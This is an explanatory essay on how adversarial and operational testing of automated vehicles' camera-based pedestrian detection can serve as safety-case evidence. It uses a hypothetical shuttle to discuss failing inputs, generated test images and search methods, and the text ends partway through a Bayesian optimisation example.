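# Adversarial Testing as Evidence for the Safety of Camera-Based Perception in Automated Vehicles

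## Camera perception, safety cases and the claims at issue

An automated vehicle does some or all of the driving itself, so it has to keep track of its surroundings, including where the lane goes, which signs apply and whether someone is about to step off the kerb. Much of this information comes from cameras. A trained neural network converts each image into a list of objects, a step that engineers call perception. The network sometimes makes errors, and these can occur in scenes that a human driver would find easy. Developers therefore pay experts and run search programs to find scenes that cause errors before the vehicle meets them in traffic. This testing produces a collection of failures, a record of the hours spent searching, and sometimes a long period in which nobody found a failure. Developers would like to present all this as evidence that the vehicle is safe, but how well it supports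 their case depends on exactly what they claim.

Regulation has made the question more important. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reports that a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous vehicles on 24 June 2026, and that they should take effect in January 2027. According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and its monitoring of vehicles in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, and whoever assesses it has to decide how strongly each piece of evidence supports that argument.

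### From pixels to objects

A camera image reaches the computer as a grid of pixels, each represented by three numbers for red, green and blue. A two-megapixel camera delivers about six million numbers per frame. The detector, a neural network, passes them through many layers of arithmetic whose coefficients come from training on labelled images. It outputs candidate objects, each with a rectangle around it (a bounding box), a class such as "pedestrian" or "car", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Software then drops candidates that score below a chosen threshold and merges boxes that overlap on the same object. With a lower threshold, the system misses fewer pedestrians but reports more that aren't there.

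Lanes and signs need other kinds of output. The network may fit curves to lanes or label individual pixels as lane marking. It finds a sign first and then assigns it a meaning, such as a speed limit of 30. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) describes the typical arrangement, in which the network takes camera images and passes a list of objects or a segmentation map (a class label for every pixel) to the planning module, which decides how the vehicle should move. A tracker usually links detections across frames to estimate where each object is heading. Many vehicles also combine the camera's results with those from radar and from lidar, which measures distance by laser.

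*The missing link* (2021) defines a perception task as a function *T*: *X* → *Y* that gives the true answer for every image, where *X* is the set of possible camera images and *Y* the set of possible answers, such as sets of bounding boxes. The component that engineers build is a second function, *C*: *X* → *Y*, which approximates *T*. An error is an image *x* for which *C*(*x*) differs from *T*(*x*) by more than the application can tolerate. The paper also assigns each image a probability of occurring while the vehicle drives in its intended conditions using *C*. This probability depends on *C* because the component's output can affect which images the camera takes next. For example, a detector that reports pedestrians late brings the vehicle closer to them.

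### A shuttle as running example

A hypothetical driverless electric shuttle carries ten passengers around a town centre at no more than 25 km/h. All its figures are invented. One camera behind the windscreen takes 20 frames a second, a detector looks for pedestrians in each frame, and the shuttle brakes when the detector reports one in its path. The developer's written requirement is that the detector must report any pedestrian in or entering the path within 15 metres, no later than 0.3 seconds after the person comes into view. The setting resembles a hypothetical case in *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025), in which an automated vehicle approaches a row of parked vehicles with a pedestrian nearby and the safety goal is to prevent collisions with vulnerable road users.

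*A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) distinguishes uncertainty about an object's existence, its class and its state. An existence error can be a miss, or false negative, in which a pedestrian stands in the road but the detector reports nothing, so the shuttle does not brake. It can also be a false detection, or false positive, in which the detector reports a pedestrian who is not there, perhaps a figure printed on a bus-shelter poster, and the shuttle brakes hard with passengers standing in the aisle. Class errors can matter too. If the detector classifies a person pushing a bicycle as a cyclist, the planner will predict faster movement than occurs. State errors concern quantities such as position and speed. If the software places a person on the pavement when she is a metre into the roadway, the shuttle may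 not brake for her.

A correct detection can also come too late. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from between two parked vans 12 metres ahead of the shuttle, which is travelling at 25 km/h, or 6.9 metres a second. If the detector takes its permitted 0.3 seconds and the brakes need another 0.2 seconds to respond, the shuttle travels 3.5 metres before it starts to slow. Braking at 4 metres per second squared takes another 6.0 metres, so the shuttle stops 2.5 metres short of the pedestrian. Each further frame without a detection adds 0.35 metres to the stopping distance. Seven such frames use up nearly all of the 2.5 metres, and with an eighth the shuttle hits the pedestrian.

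Pavlitska and colleagues include several of these errors in a risk analysis of perception networks for highly automated cars. They judge that a driver might be able to regain control after a false obstacle triggers a wrong manoeuvre, but that a delayed response leaves no time for a driver to step in. The shuttle has no driver to intervene in either case.

### Why no complete specification exists

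Testers of ordinary software can usually look up the right answer. If a routine computes brake pressure from speed and distance using a formula, any output that departs from the formula is wrong. Perception has no comparable formula. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) asks, "What is the specification for recognizing a pedestrian?" and answers that rules capture such categories only partly, so people also need examples to convey them. This is why developers use machine learning for perception. But the lack of a complete specification conflicts with ISO 26262, the car industry's main standard on electrical and electronic faults, which assumes that engineers can specify a component completely and check each stage of the design against that specification.

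The 2018 paper rejects the view that the training images, with their human labels, are the specification. Training pushes the network to agree with those labels, so its agreement with them afterwards cannot count as independent verification. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) adds that a training set is necessarily incomplete, and that nobody has a clear way to assure that a network trained on it will always avoid the corresponding hazards.

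Partial specifications remain possible and useful. The 2017 paper gives the example that a pedestrian must be less than nine feet tall, a rule that can filter out some false detections. Developers can also carefully specify what the training and test data must contain. The shuttle's requirement is partial too. It fixes a distance and a time, but people must still judge whether "pedestrian" includes a man in a mascot costume or a toddler in a pushchair. The developer can rule on such cases as they arise, but no list of rulings will be complete. Hoss and colleagues report the resulting conclusion in the literature that engineers cannot fully verify perception and that testing it is in general incomplete. A test can compare the detector's output with a person's label on a particular image, but since no full specification exists, even passing a million such comparisons would not establish conformity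 with one.

### Unsafe without a fault

The detector may miss the person between the vans even when the shuttle's camera works and its processor computes exactly what the program prescribes. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) addresses this situation in ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*. The standard covers hazards from functional insufficiencies, meaning gaps in the specification or limits in what the technology can do, while ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctions. One example in ISO 21448 is an emergency braking system on a motorway that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. Another concerns the optical properties of the windscreen in front of a camera.

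The standard relies on the operational design domain (ODD), the specific conditions in which the developer intends the system to work. These can concern place, time, environment and the vehicle's own state, such as its speed. The shuttle's ODD might be one four-kilometre loop at up to 25 km/h, by day or under street lighting, with no snow on the road. A failure in a blizzard would then lie outside the ODD and raise the separate question of whether the shuttle recognises a blizzard and stops operating.

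An insufficiency can remain inactive within the ODD until a triggering condition occurs, which is ISO's term for a specific condition of a scenario that activates the insufficiency and so contributes to hazardous behaviour. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) illustrates this with a cruise-control system whose radar has too narrow a field of view for curved roads. The system works as intended in the ordinary scenario but detects a slower vehicle late on a bend. Similarly, the shuttle might be poor at recognising dark figures against a bright background, and low sun behind a pedestrian would be the triggering condition. Even a thousand passed tests at noon would provide no evidence about that weakness.

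A wrong output from the detector also does not always make the vehicle behave hazardously. ISO calls such an output an output insufficiency, and it can contribute to hazardous behaviour by itself or together with insufficiencies of other components. If the detector loses a pedestrian for a single frame, the tracker may fill in the missing position, and the shuttle then brakes as it should.

ISO 21448 does not cover deliberate attacks, which are left to a separate security standard, but the distinction between accidental failures and attacks is less clear in practice. Pavlitska and colleagues analyse the two together because the same sensitivity to small changes in an image can both cause an accidental failure and be exploited by an attacker.

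ISO 21448 also sorts driving scenarios into four areas by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. The table uses the numbering from *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025). The shuttle scenes are invented.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: a pedestrian crosses at noon and the shuttle brakes in time | Area 2: low sun stands behind the pedestrian, and the developer knows that detection comes late |
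| Unknown | Area 4: someone crosses carrying a surfboard, which no tester has thought of, and the shuttle copes | Area 3: someone crosses carrying a tall mirror, which no tester has thought of, and the shuttle would not brake |

Patel and colleagues describe the aim as evaluating and reducing the risk in Areas 2 and 3. Testers and analysts first discover hazardous scenarios, which moves those scenarios from Area 3 to Area 2. The developer then improves the system, or narrows the ODD so that the scenario no longer arises, for instance by suspending the shuttle on a west-facing street in the hour before sunset.

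Searching for failures is useful because it is one way to move scenarios out of Area 3, but nobody can tell how many remain there. After twelve discoveries, the shuttle could have one hidden weakness left or a thousand. The areas also don't indicate how often scenarios occur. An undiscovered scenario might come up every afternoon on the loop or once in the life of the fleet.

### Kinds of testing and the case they feed

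Adversarial testing deliberately looks for failing inputs, whether or not an attacker is assumed. A failing input is an image, sequence or scene on which the perception system breaks a stated requirement. Expert-led testing is adversarial testing in which skilled people choose or build the test cases. Operational testing draws inputs from the operational profile, which is the probability distribution of inputs that the developer expects in real use.

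In expert-led testing, an engineer might send a colleague in a dark coat to stand in front of the shuttle at sunset. Operational testing might instead record every pedestrian encounter on a random sample of ordinary trips. Both may produce the same video of a missed pedestrian, but only the random sample also provides information about how often such misses occur.

Results of either sort enter a safety case as evidence. In *Methods for the Safety Assurance of Perception DNNs in AD*, Schwalbe (2023) describes the usual structure, in which a top claim is divided into sub-claims or requirements and an argument links these to the evidence. She uses a definition from Bishop and Bloomfield (1998) that ties the case to a given application in a given environment. A case for the shuttle on its loop would therefore not cover the same shuttle in another town. The draft UN rules require manufacturers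 to submit claims, arguments and evidence to show that the system is free from unreasonable risk, according to Connected Automated Driving's summary, *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*.

### Four claims

Four different claims might rest on the results of adversarial testing. They run from weakest to strongest:

1. The detector fails on this input.
2. This version of the detector is harder to break than the last one.
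3. The search was competent, and the developer dealt with its findings.
4. In use, the detector fails less often than a stated number.

A single recording can establish that the detector fails on a given input. It shows the pedestrian in front of the low sun and the detector's output for each frame, which reviewers can compare with the requirement. They can still disagree about whether the scene lies within the ODD or whether the label is right, but they can settle this by examining the scene. One failure disproves the claim that the detector always meets its requirement, but it doesn't establish how much the failure matters.

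A claim that a new version is harder to break depends on a comparison of two searches. Suppose testers needed two hours to find a first failure in the spring version of the shuttle's detector and nine hours in the autumn version. The detector may have improved, but the testers may also have been different people or have run out of ideas, or the developer may have trained the autumn version on the scenes that broke the spring one. The comparison needs two searches that were alike in everything except the detector. Even then it is only relative, because a detector can be harder to break than a poor earlier version and still perform poorly.

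The claim that the search was competent is mainly about people. Its evidence includes who the testers were, how long they worked, what access they had to the system, which parts of the ODD they tried, and what was done about each failure. For the low-sun failure, the file might show a retrained detector and new sunset tests, or the suspension of service on the west-facing street. An assessor can check all of this but cannot tell from it whether competent, diligent testers overlooked the mirror.

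A claim about the failure rate quantifies the risk itself. For the shuttle, the claim might be that the detector misses, or reports too late, fewer than one pedestrian in its path per 100,000 kilometres. In ISO 21448, an acceptance criterion states the tolerable level of risk, such as one accident per so many kilometres based on traffic statistics. A validation target states a result that would show the criterion is met, such as an endurance run of a given length without hazardous behaviour. UL 4600, a voluntary standard for autonomous products that Hoss and colleagues review in draft form, also requires at least false negative and false positive rates to support the claim that perception performs acceptably. The rate must refer to the mixture of scenes that the shuttle will meet on its loop. Adversarial testers deliberately depart from that mixture by choosing scenes where they expect the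 detector to fail. If it fails in 40 of their 100 chosen scenes, the 40 per cent rate applies only to those scenes, and the rate on the loop could be a tiny fraction of it.

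## What counts as a failing input

The figure of 40 failures in 100 chosen scenes already depends on decisions about what counts as a failure. Suppose two testers review the same day of recordings from the shuttle. One counts every frame in which the detector missed a visible person, and reports 900 failures. The other counts only the occasions when a pedestrian in the path went unreported for more than 0.3 seconds, and reports three. Both counts are correct, but nobody can interpret either without knowing what the developer required the detector to see and whether its errors would have affected the shuttle's driving. If the testers also use altered or computer-generated images, someone has to decide whether those images are realistic.

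### What the detector has to see

No software could detect a pedestrian in fog so thick that the camera image contains no trace of them, so the shuttle's requirement, which covers "any pedestrian", can't be meant literally. A miss in light haze is plainly the detector's fault, and the developer needs a rule for deciding which misses count as failures in conditions between these two.

Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, proposed human eyesight as the standard. If a change to an image does not affect a person's decision, it should not affect the network's decision either. To apply this, they needed a single scale for frost, blur, brightness and other changes. The settings of the software that adds frost can't serve as that scale, because the same setting can ruin one photograph and barely alter another. They used Visual Information Fidelity (VIF),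 an automatic measure of image quality that tracks human opinion closely and equals 1 when the changed image is as good as the original. They defined the visual change, Δv, as 1 − VIF, or 0 if people cannot see the change or it improves the image.

They then measured how much image change people can tolerate. About 2,000 online participants saw photographs for 200 milliseconds each and chose between "car" and "not car". Some photographs were originals, and others had one of eight changes, picked with the help of a checklist of computer-vision hazards. Five people judged each picture. For each kind of change, the team looked for the Δv at which human performance dropped significantly. With frost, people stayed as accurate up to a Δv of 0.84 and kept giving the same answers up to 0.91.

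Two requirements follow from these ranges. Correctness-preservation requires a network to be at least as accurate on the changed images as on the originals, within the range where human accuracy holds. Prediction-preservation requires the network's answers to stay steady within the range where human answers do. Testers can check prediction-preservation without knowing the correct answers, so they don't have to label every test image.

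None of the 13 image classifiers that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95 per cent confidence. Failing did not necessarily mean that a network fell short, because the test passed only networks shown to meet the requirements. ResNet50, a widely used classifier, scored 99.53 per cent on the originals and 99.08 per cent with added noise. To pass, the drop plus 1.645 standard deviations had to be zero or less, but the sum was 0.0045 + 1.645 × 0.0061, or about 0.0145. With that much scatter, a network with no measured drop would also have failed. Other networks clearly fell short. One trained on small, low-resolution images lost eight percentage points under changes of contrast.

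The slogan in the paper's title is about single images, but the paper's formal requirements compare averages. A detector could therefore miss a plainly visible pedestrian in one frosted image and still comply. It could also comply if it were equally bad on clear and frosted images. In one of the paper's small examples, ResNet50 passes because it is right a third of the time both before and after the change. To label individual images as failing inputs, the shuttle's developer would have to turn the human range into a rule for each image. The rule might require the detector to report any pedestrian whom nine out of ten people notice in a brief view.

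The developer would also have to repeat the human experiment, because thresholds do not transfer between kinds of image. On the low-resolution images, people tolerated frost only up to a Δv of 0.61. The experiment also showed people a still photograph for a fifth of a second, whereas drivers watch a moving scene and have to judge distance as well as identify objects. Still, the basic comparison has held up. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (2024) found a larger gap between people and networks than earlier work had detected, especially for blur, and warned that testing only part of the range of visual change can bias the result.

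Railway researchers have measured human performance as detection distance, which is closer to the shuttle's requirement. *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (2025) lists distances at which people detected objects on the track, ranging from 147 to 600 metres for an adult-sized target and from 106 to 320 metres for a child-sized one. The paper also cites an estimate that train drivers can avoid only about 28 per cent of collisions in good visibility, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 16 to 40 per cent. Human performance can therefore be a low standard. If most drivers would overlook a person in dark clothes between two street lamps, a rule based on human eyesight would not count it as a failure when the detector misses her too. The shuttle runs under street lighting, so its developer would have to require better than human detection there or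 make the shuttle go slower.

### Whether the image is realistic

Programs can alter photographs, or generate new images, until a network gets the answer wrong. This can produce many failures, but some of the images no longer match their assumed labels. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, call an input valid if a person can confidently give it a label from the system's domain. A photograph of a car is not a valid input for an animal classifier, although the classifier will still label it as an animal. They distinguish validity from realism, since a digitally altered dog can look unrealistic and still be recognisable as an animal.

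"When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs" compares five generators on the classification of handwritten digits, photographed house numbers and everyday objects. Every image had already made a classifier give an answer other than the expected one. Two programs and 220 people then judged whether the images were valid, with two people judging each image. The programs accepted 84 per cent of the images and agreed with the human verdicts 78 per cent of the time.

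The larger problem was that many generated images no longer matched their labels. Each generator starts from an image with a known label, a 5 in both digit tasks, and keeps that label after changing the image. If the changes turn the 5 into a 1 and the classifier outputs "1", the program records a failure even though the classifier is correct. On average, only 38 per cent of the valid house-number images still showed the original digit.

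One generator, Sinvad, alters the internal code from which another network generates images. Two human judges assessed 100 of its house-number images that were reported as failures. They agreed on whether 74 were valid, accepting 67 of those, and disagreed on the other 26. Only 9 per cent of the valid images kept their label, which leaves about six confirmed errors by the classifier.

Automatic checking would not have corrected the count. When another generator, DeepJanus, redrew house numbers in black and white, the checking programs rejected almost all of the images, while people accepted 61 per cent. With everyday objects, the programs made the opposite mistake and accepted all 20 of Sinvad's pictures. The human judges agreed with each other on only ten of these, and rejected four of those ten as meaningless.

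The study used images of digits and pizzas, so its percentages do not carry over to the shuttle's street scenes. It also did not include diffusion models, which build an image by removing noise in steps and can produce convincing street scenes. But a convincing image can still have the wrong label, as Sinvad's house numbers did. If a generator is supposed to add rain to a street and also turns the pedestrian at the kerb into a litter bin, the detector's output of no pedestrian is correct, so someone has to check each image before counting it as a failure.

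An image can also pass the human check even though the shuttle's camera would never take it. People accepted at least 96 per cent of the images from DLFuzz, which alters pixels very slightly, the most consistent result of any generator. Riccio and Tonella nevertheless regard pixel changes as more relevant to security testing than to functional testing, because similar corruption rarely occurs in the field unless the camera malfunctions. Such an image may reveal a real sensitivity in the detector, but the developer cannot record it as something that will happen on the loop.

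### From error to harm

An error on a realistic, correctly labeled image may still have no consequence. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) extends the cause-and-effect model in ISO 21448 to errors that unfold over time. Suppose low sun makes the shuttle's detector miss a pedestrian for several consecutive frames. The tracker drops her, the planner does not brake, and the shuttle hits her if she is close enough and stays in the path. The sequence can stop at any step. The tracker may keep tracking her through the missed frames, the shuttle may brake late but hard enough, or the pedestrian may step back.

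They also sort the conditions of a scene by whether each affects the camera image, the consequences of a detection error, or both. The colour of a pedestrian's coat can affect the image but not what happens if the shuttle fails to brake. Road grip affects the consequences by changing the stopping distance, but it does not affect the image. The pedestrian's presence affects both. Varying the coat therefore tests for detection errors, while wetting the road tests how serious those errors would be.

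The shuttle's figures show that a broken requirement does not always lead to a collision, and that a collision can happen without one. If a pedestrian steps out 12 metres ahead and the detector takes 0.35 seconds, it breaks its requirement, but the shuttle still stops about two metres short of him. If he steps out 9 metres ahead, the shuttle hits him even when the detector takes its permitted 0.3 seconds, because the shuttle needs 9.5 metres to stop. A list of failing inputs would omit this second case, although either the requirement is too weak for that scene or the speed is too high.

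Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, searched for perception errors that are small by the usual measures but still cause a crash. In a driving simulator, they corrupted the information that reached the planner. Their program first hid one vehicle from the planner completely. If this caused a collision, the program shortened the disappearance to roughly the briefest one that still did. It then restored detections at random, with small position and orientation errors, and kept a change only if the detection score rose and the collision still happened.

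The team measured perception with the nuScenes detection score, which combines how many objects a detector finds with how accurately it places them, and equals 1 for perfect perception. In a left turn across oncoming traffic, the search began with 48 misses against 330 correct detections and a score of 0.93. It ended with one miss against 389 correct detections, an average position error of six centimetres and a score of 0.98, and the planner still caused a collision. Most of the errors the team found scored above the 99th percentile of what a real camera-and-lidar detector had achieved on recorded drives. The left-turn error scored 0.99 on a version of the score that penalises long gaps in detection.

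A detection score averages over a whole drive, but a collision can depend on a few moments near one vehicle. The errors clustered at those moments, and some shifted a vehicle's apparent position in successive frames in a way that misled the tracker. A developer who counted only drives scoring below 0.9 as failures would have passed the left turn, but might fail a drive on which the detector missed dozens of people walking away from the road.

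These results show which detection errors planners can handle without a collision, but not that any detector makes such errors. The researchers injected the errors directly, so no camera image produced them and there is no failing input in the sense used here. The errors were fairly likely under a statistical model of the real detector, but 100 random samples from that model in each scenario produced no collision, and small random changes to the harmful errors usually made them harmless. Sadeghi and colleagues conclude that they cannot show whether the total probability of such errors exceeds a given safety threshold.

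One missed frame and a six-centimetre displacement would not break the shuttle's 0.3-second rule, so whether an input counts as failing depends on how the requirement is written. Czarnecki and Kuwajima begin with a hazardous behaviour, such as an unintended interruption of braking, and work backwards to the patterns of perception error that would produce it. Their requirement limits how often the detector may produce those patterns. An input that fails such a requirement is relevant to the vehicle's safety, to the extent that the model of the vehicle is right.

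### Hard cases

Suppose the detector reports a pedestrian, loses her for one frame and finds her again. This recording is not a failing input, because the shuttle's requirement limits only the time to the first report. It would be one if the developer had required a detection in every frame. Czarnecki and Kuwajima point out that harder braking can make up for a momentary miss but perhaps not for a persistent one. When the pedestrian stepped out between the parked vans, the shuttle could tolerate seven frames beyond the permitted time but not an eighth, even though the eighth looks just like the others. Logging each of those frames as a separate failure makes little sense, because the testers have found one failing sequence. The developer should add a limit on the total time the detector may lose someone during an approach, whether in one stretch or several.

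If the shuttle is waiting at a stop and its detector misses someone crossing the road 60 metres ahead, this is not a failing input, because the requirement extends only to 15 metres. The miss also poses no immediate danger, since the shuttle is stationary. A tester might still note what the person was wearing and try the same clothes at 12 metres. If the detector misses someone standing in the path 10 metres ahead, the input does count as failing, because the requirement makes no exception for a stationary shuttle. If the detector still misses the person when the doors close, the shuttle will pull away towards them, so the obvious follow-up is to test departures.

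The painted wall comes from a March 2025 video by Mark Rober, a YouTuber and former NASA engineer, in which a Tesla Model Y drove through a Styrofoam wall painted to look like the road ahead. According to Popular Science's *Man tests if Tesla on Autopilot will slam through foam wall*, Rober was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance function, at 40 mph, and a Lexus with lidar stopped in front of the wall.

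George (2025) updated *YouTuber Fools Tesla Autopilot With A Painted Wall* with objections to the video from The Verge, which reported that Autopilot appeared to be off during parts of the test, that Rober had used several takes, and that Luminar, which made the lidar on the Lexus, had promoted the result. Rober then posted raw footage and, The Express Tribune reported, claimed that Autopilot had disengaged 17 frames before the impact while his feet were off the pedals. At 30 frames a second, that is about 0.6 seconds, in which a car at 40 mph travels about 10 metres, too short a distance to stop in. If Autopilot was on until then, the late disengagement does not explain why the car had not already braked.

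Another YouTuber, Kyle Paul, repeated the test with Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more advanced system. InsideEVs reported that a Model Y with the older computer did not detect the wall on any attempt, so the driver had to brake. A Cybertruck with newer hardware did detect it, according to Futurism. So if the wall counts as a failing input, it does so only for a particular version of the system. The two vehicles differed in cameras, computer and software, and the test cannot show which of these caused the different results.

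Whether the fake wall is a failing input depends on the requirement, and the videos didn't test the cars against a specific one. Hitting the wall would not violate the shuttle's requirement, which concerns pedestrians, but it would violate a rule that the vehicle must stop for any solid object across its lane. Rober argued that people would notice small visual inconsistencies and would not hit the wall. This is the same standard that Hu and colleagues use, but his claim is a guess until someone shows the wall to drivers and records when they notice it. The wall certainly matters to the vehicle's safety and is physically real, unlike many generated images, though George remarked that nobody is likely to drive into a fake wall by accident. Rober's less famous test, with a mannequin in the road in simulated rain and fog, bears more directly on ordinary driving. The Tesla had trouble detecting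 the mannequin, while the Lexus stopped.

The last case is a patterned sticker, designed by an attacker, that makes the detector miss anyone who wears it on a rucksack. The wearer is visibly a pedestrian, so the detector breaks its requirement and the scene is a failing input. The pattern would not appear on a road unless someone put it there, so how often the shuttle meets it depends on people's intentions, which recordings of past traffic cannot show. The developer should therefore list this failure separately from the low-sun failure and pass it to the security team. Before that, the testers could try a few dozen ordinary rucksacks with stripes, logos and reflective patches. If the detector misses some of those wearers too, the sticker exaggerates a weakness that ordinary rucksacks can also trigger, including those worn to school.

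## How people and programs search for failing inputs

The shuttle's testers know about low sun because somebody thought to try a sunset, but they can't try everything. If a street scene has seven adjustable features, such as the height of the sun, the thickness of the fog and the colour of a coat, and each has ten settings, there are ten million versions of the scene. At 30 seconds of simulation each, running them all would take more than nine years. The failures testers find therefore depend on how they choose the small fraction they run.

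Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2021), in *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems*, reviewed 86 papers on ways to pick test scenarios. A tester usually starts with a situation described in words, such as a pedestrian crossing from behind a parked bus, and turns it into a list of parameters, each with a range of values. Choosing one value from each range gives a single scene that a simulator can run. Search methods differ in who or what chooses the values and in how much one result influences the next choice.

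### Scenes that experts design

On a test track, testers control who crosses the road, what they wear and where they step out, and can vary the lighting by waiting for it to change. They can use what they know about how cameras and neural networks fail to choose the first test, then use the detector's response to choose the next.

Suppose an engineer suspects that low sun is a problem for the shuttle. At sunset, a colleague in a grey coat steps out 12 metres ahead. The detector reports him after 0.15 seconds, within the permitted 0.3, but with a confidence of 0.55, compared with 0.9 for the same walk at noon. She follows up on this drop by swapping the grey coat for a black one, and the delay rises to 0.25 seconds. She then has him push a bicycle, guessing that its frame will break up his outline, and the delay rises to 0.4 seconds. She found a failing input in three sunset runs because she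 noticed the drop in confidence and guessed at its cause. But the sun stays low for perhaps half an hour, so she gets only a dozen runs in an evening. If she files only the last recording, nobody can later reconstruct the two earlier runs and the guess that led to it.

Experts also search recordings of ordinary driving, where they control only which moments they look at. One camera at 20 frames a second produces 576,000 frames in an eight-hour day, so software usually has to narrow them down. It might flag every moment when a pedestrian disappears from the detector's output and comes back, or first appears very close to the shuttle. A reviewer then checks whether the person was visible all along. Failures found this way are real, whereas those found in a simulator might not be. But this filter misses anyone the detector never reported. To find those people, the reviewer has to compare the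 detector's output with a second sensor's or watch some unflagged video.

Expert judgement also limits what automated searches can find. In *Adaptive scenario selection for simulative testing of perception functions in automated driving*, Bernhard (2024) let programs vary the weather, the light and the pedestrian in thousands of simulated scenes. But he took the eight underlying situations from the pedestrian tests of Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe. The simulated pedestrians could walk, text, crouch, limp, stumble or move as if drunk. None lay in the road after a fall, so the search could not have shown whether the detector would miss someone who did.

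### Fixed changes to images

Testers can save work by starting from images that already have labels and applying a standard list of changes, such as blur, noise or artificial fog. They choose the list and the strengths, and a program works through every combination without using earlier results to guide later tests. As long as a change leaves each object where it was, the old labels still apply, so one labelled drive can yield thousands of tests. The output is a score for each kind of change at each strength.

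Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025), in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, collected 38 kinds of image change from earlier research and tested 32. They dropped most of the others because the results no longer looked like valid driving images, as when a rotation turns the road upside down. They dropped zoom blur because it took 96 milliseconds per frame, and the faster of their two simulators allows only 33. They set the strengths by increasing each change until they could no longer make out the scene, taking the level just before that as the maximum, and dividing the range into five steps. This method is much rougher than the experiment by Hu and colleagues, and it puts the strongest settings close to the limit of what a person can recognise.

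They ran the list on two kinds of system. The first was SegFormer, a network that assigns a class to every pixel. Its score was the area where the predicted and true regions overlap, divided by the total area they cover together, so 1 is perfect. It scored 0.66 on unaltered images. Scattered bright and dark pixels lowered the average score to 0.41, as did blending one part of the image into another. At its worst strength, blending lowered the score to 0.20. Fog averaged 0.56 and fell to 0.29 at its worst. Changes in brightness and contrast had almost no effect.

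The second system, DAVE-2, turns camera images directly into steering and throttle commands. The team trained a version for each of two simulators, Udacity and Donkey Car. The system drove ten roads at each of the five strengths, or 50 drives per kind of change. Without changes, it completed every road.

| Change to the image | SegFormer, average score (0.66 unaltered) | DAVE-2 in Udacity, drives completed | DAVE-2 in Donkey Car, drives completed |
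|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 0.64 | 30% | 96% |
| Fog | 0.56 | 54% | 90% |
| Contrast | 0.66 | 90% | 52% |
| False colour | 0.50 | 24% | 82% |
| Poisson noise (a type of random grain) | 0.50 | 100% | 98% |
| Zigzag lines | 0.66 | 100% | 100% |

The order of difficulty differs between columns. Snow made most drives fail in one simulator and hardly any in the other, while contrast did the reverse. Lambertenghi and colleagues attribute the larger number of failures in Udacity to its more realistic vehicle physics, but the trained networks also differed. A developer therefore can't rely on another system's ranking of dangerous conditions.

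A detector could pass every test on this list and still have the shuttle's known weakness, because none of the 38 kinds of change is glare. The closest is brightness, which alters the whole image, while a low sun washes out only part of it and makes a pedestrian in front of the sun look like a dark shape.

A fixed list is useful mainly because anyone can repeat it exactly on the next version of the detector. But developers can also train on it, and a good result on the same list is then weaker evidence about performance in other conditions. Lambertenghi and colleagues retrained SegFormer on altered images, and its score in simulated rain rose from 0.385 to 0.650. The retraining also introduced scenes that the network had not trained on before, so the altered images may account for only part of the gain.

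### Searching a simulator with feedback

In a simulator, the tester sets the range of each parameter and a program chooses the values. To choose well, the program needs a score that shows how close each run came to failing, because a "pass" alone doesn't indicate which values to try next. For the shuttle, the score could be the delay before the detector reports the pedestrian, with any delay over 0.3 seconds counting as a failure.

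Evolutionary search takes the scenes where the system has scored worst so far, copies them with one parameter slightly changed, runs the copies and repeats. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the runs so far and uses this model, which is quicker to evaluate than a run, to choose what to run next. Other programs favour inputs that activate parts of the network that earlier tests left inactive.

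Suppose the sun is always behind the pedestrian and only its height varies, from 0 to 40 degrees above the horizon. The program begins with three runs spread over this range. The detector takes 0.20 seconds with the sun at 5 degrees, and 0.10 seconds at both 20 and 35 degrees.

The model is a Gaussian process, which treats the delay at every untested height as an uncertain quantity related to the delays at nearby heights. A common formula sets the correlation between two heights *d* degrees apart at exp(−*d*²/2*ℓ*²), where *ℓ*, the length scale, determines how quickly the relationship fades. With *ℓ* = 8, heights 5 degrees apart have a correlation of 0.82, and heights 15 degrees apart only 0.17. Suppose the model also starts from an average delay of 0.10 seconds with a standard deviation of 0.10. For any untested height *x* it then gives

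predicted delay: *μ*(*x*) = 0.10 + **k**ᵀ**K**⁻¹(**y** − 0.10)

uncertainty: *σ*(*x*) = 0.10 × √(1 − **k**ᵀ**K**⁻¹**k**)

where **y** lists the measured delays, **k** the correlations between *x* and the tested heights, and **K** the correlations among the tested heights themselves. Close to a tested height the prediction follows the measurement and the uncertainty shrinks. Far from all of them, both return to their starting values.

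The program now needs a rule for choosing. A simple one adds two standard deviations to the prediction and picks the height with the largest total, which favours heights that look bad and also heights about which the model knows little. Three of the candidates look like this:

| Height of sun | Predicted delay (s) | Standard deviation (s) | Prediction plus two standard deviations (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
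| 0° | 0.184 | 0.056 | 0.30 |
| 12.5° | 0.155 | 0.053 | 0.26 |
| 27.5° | 0.092 | 0.053 | 0.20 |

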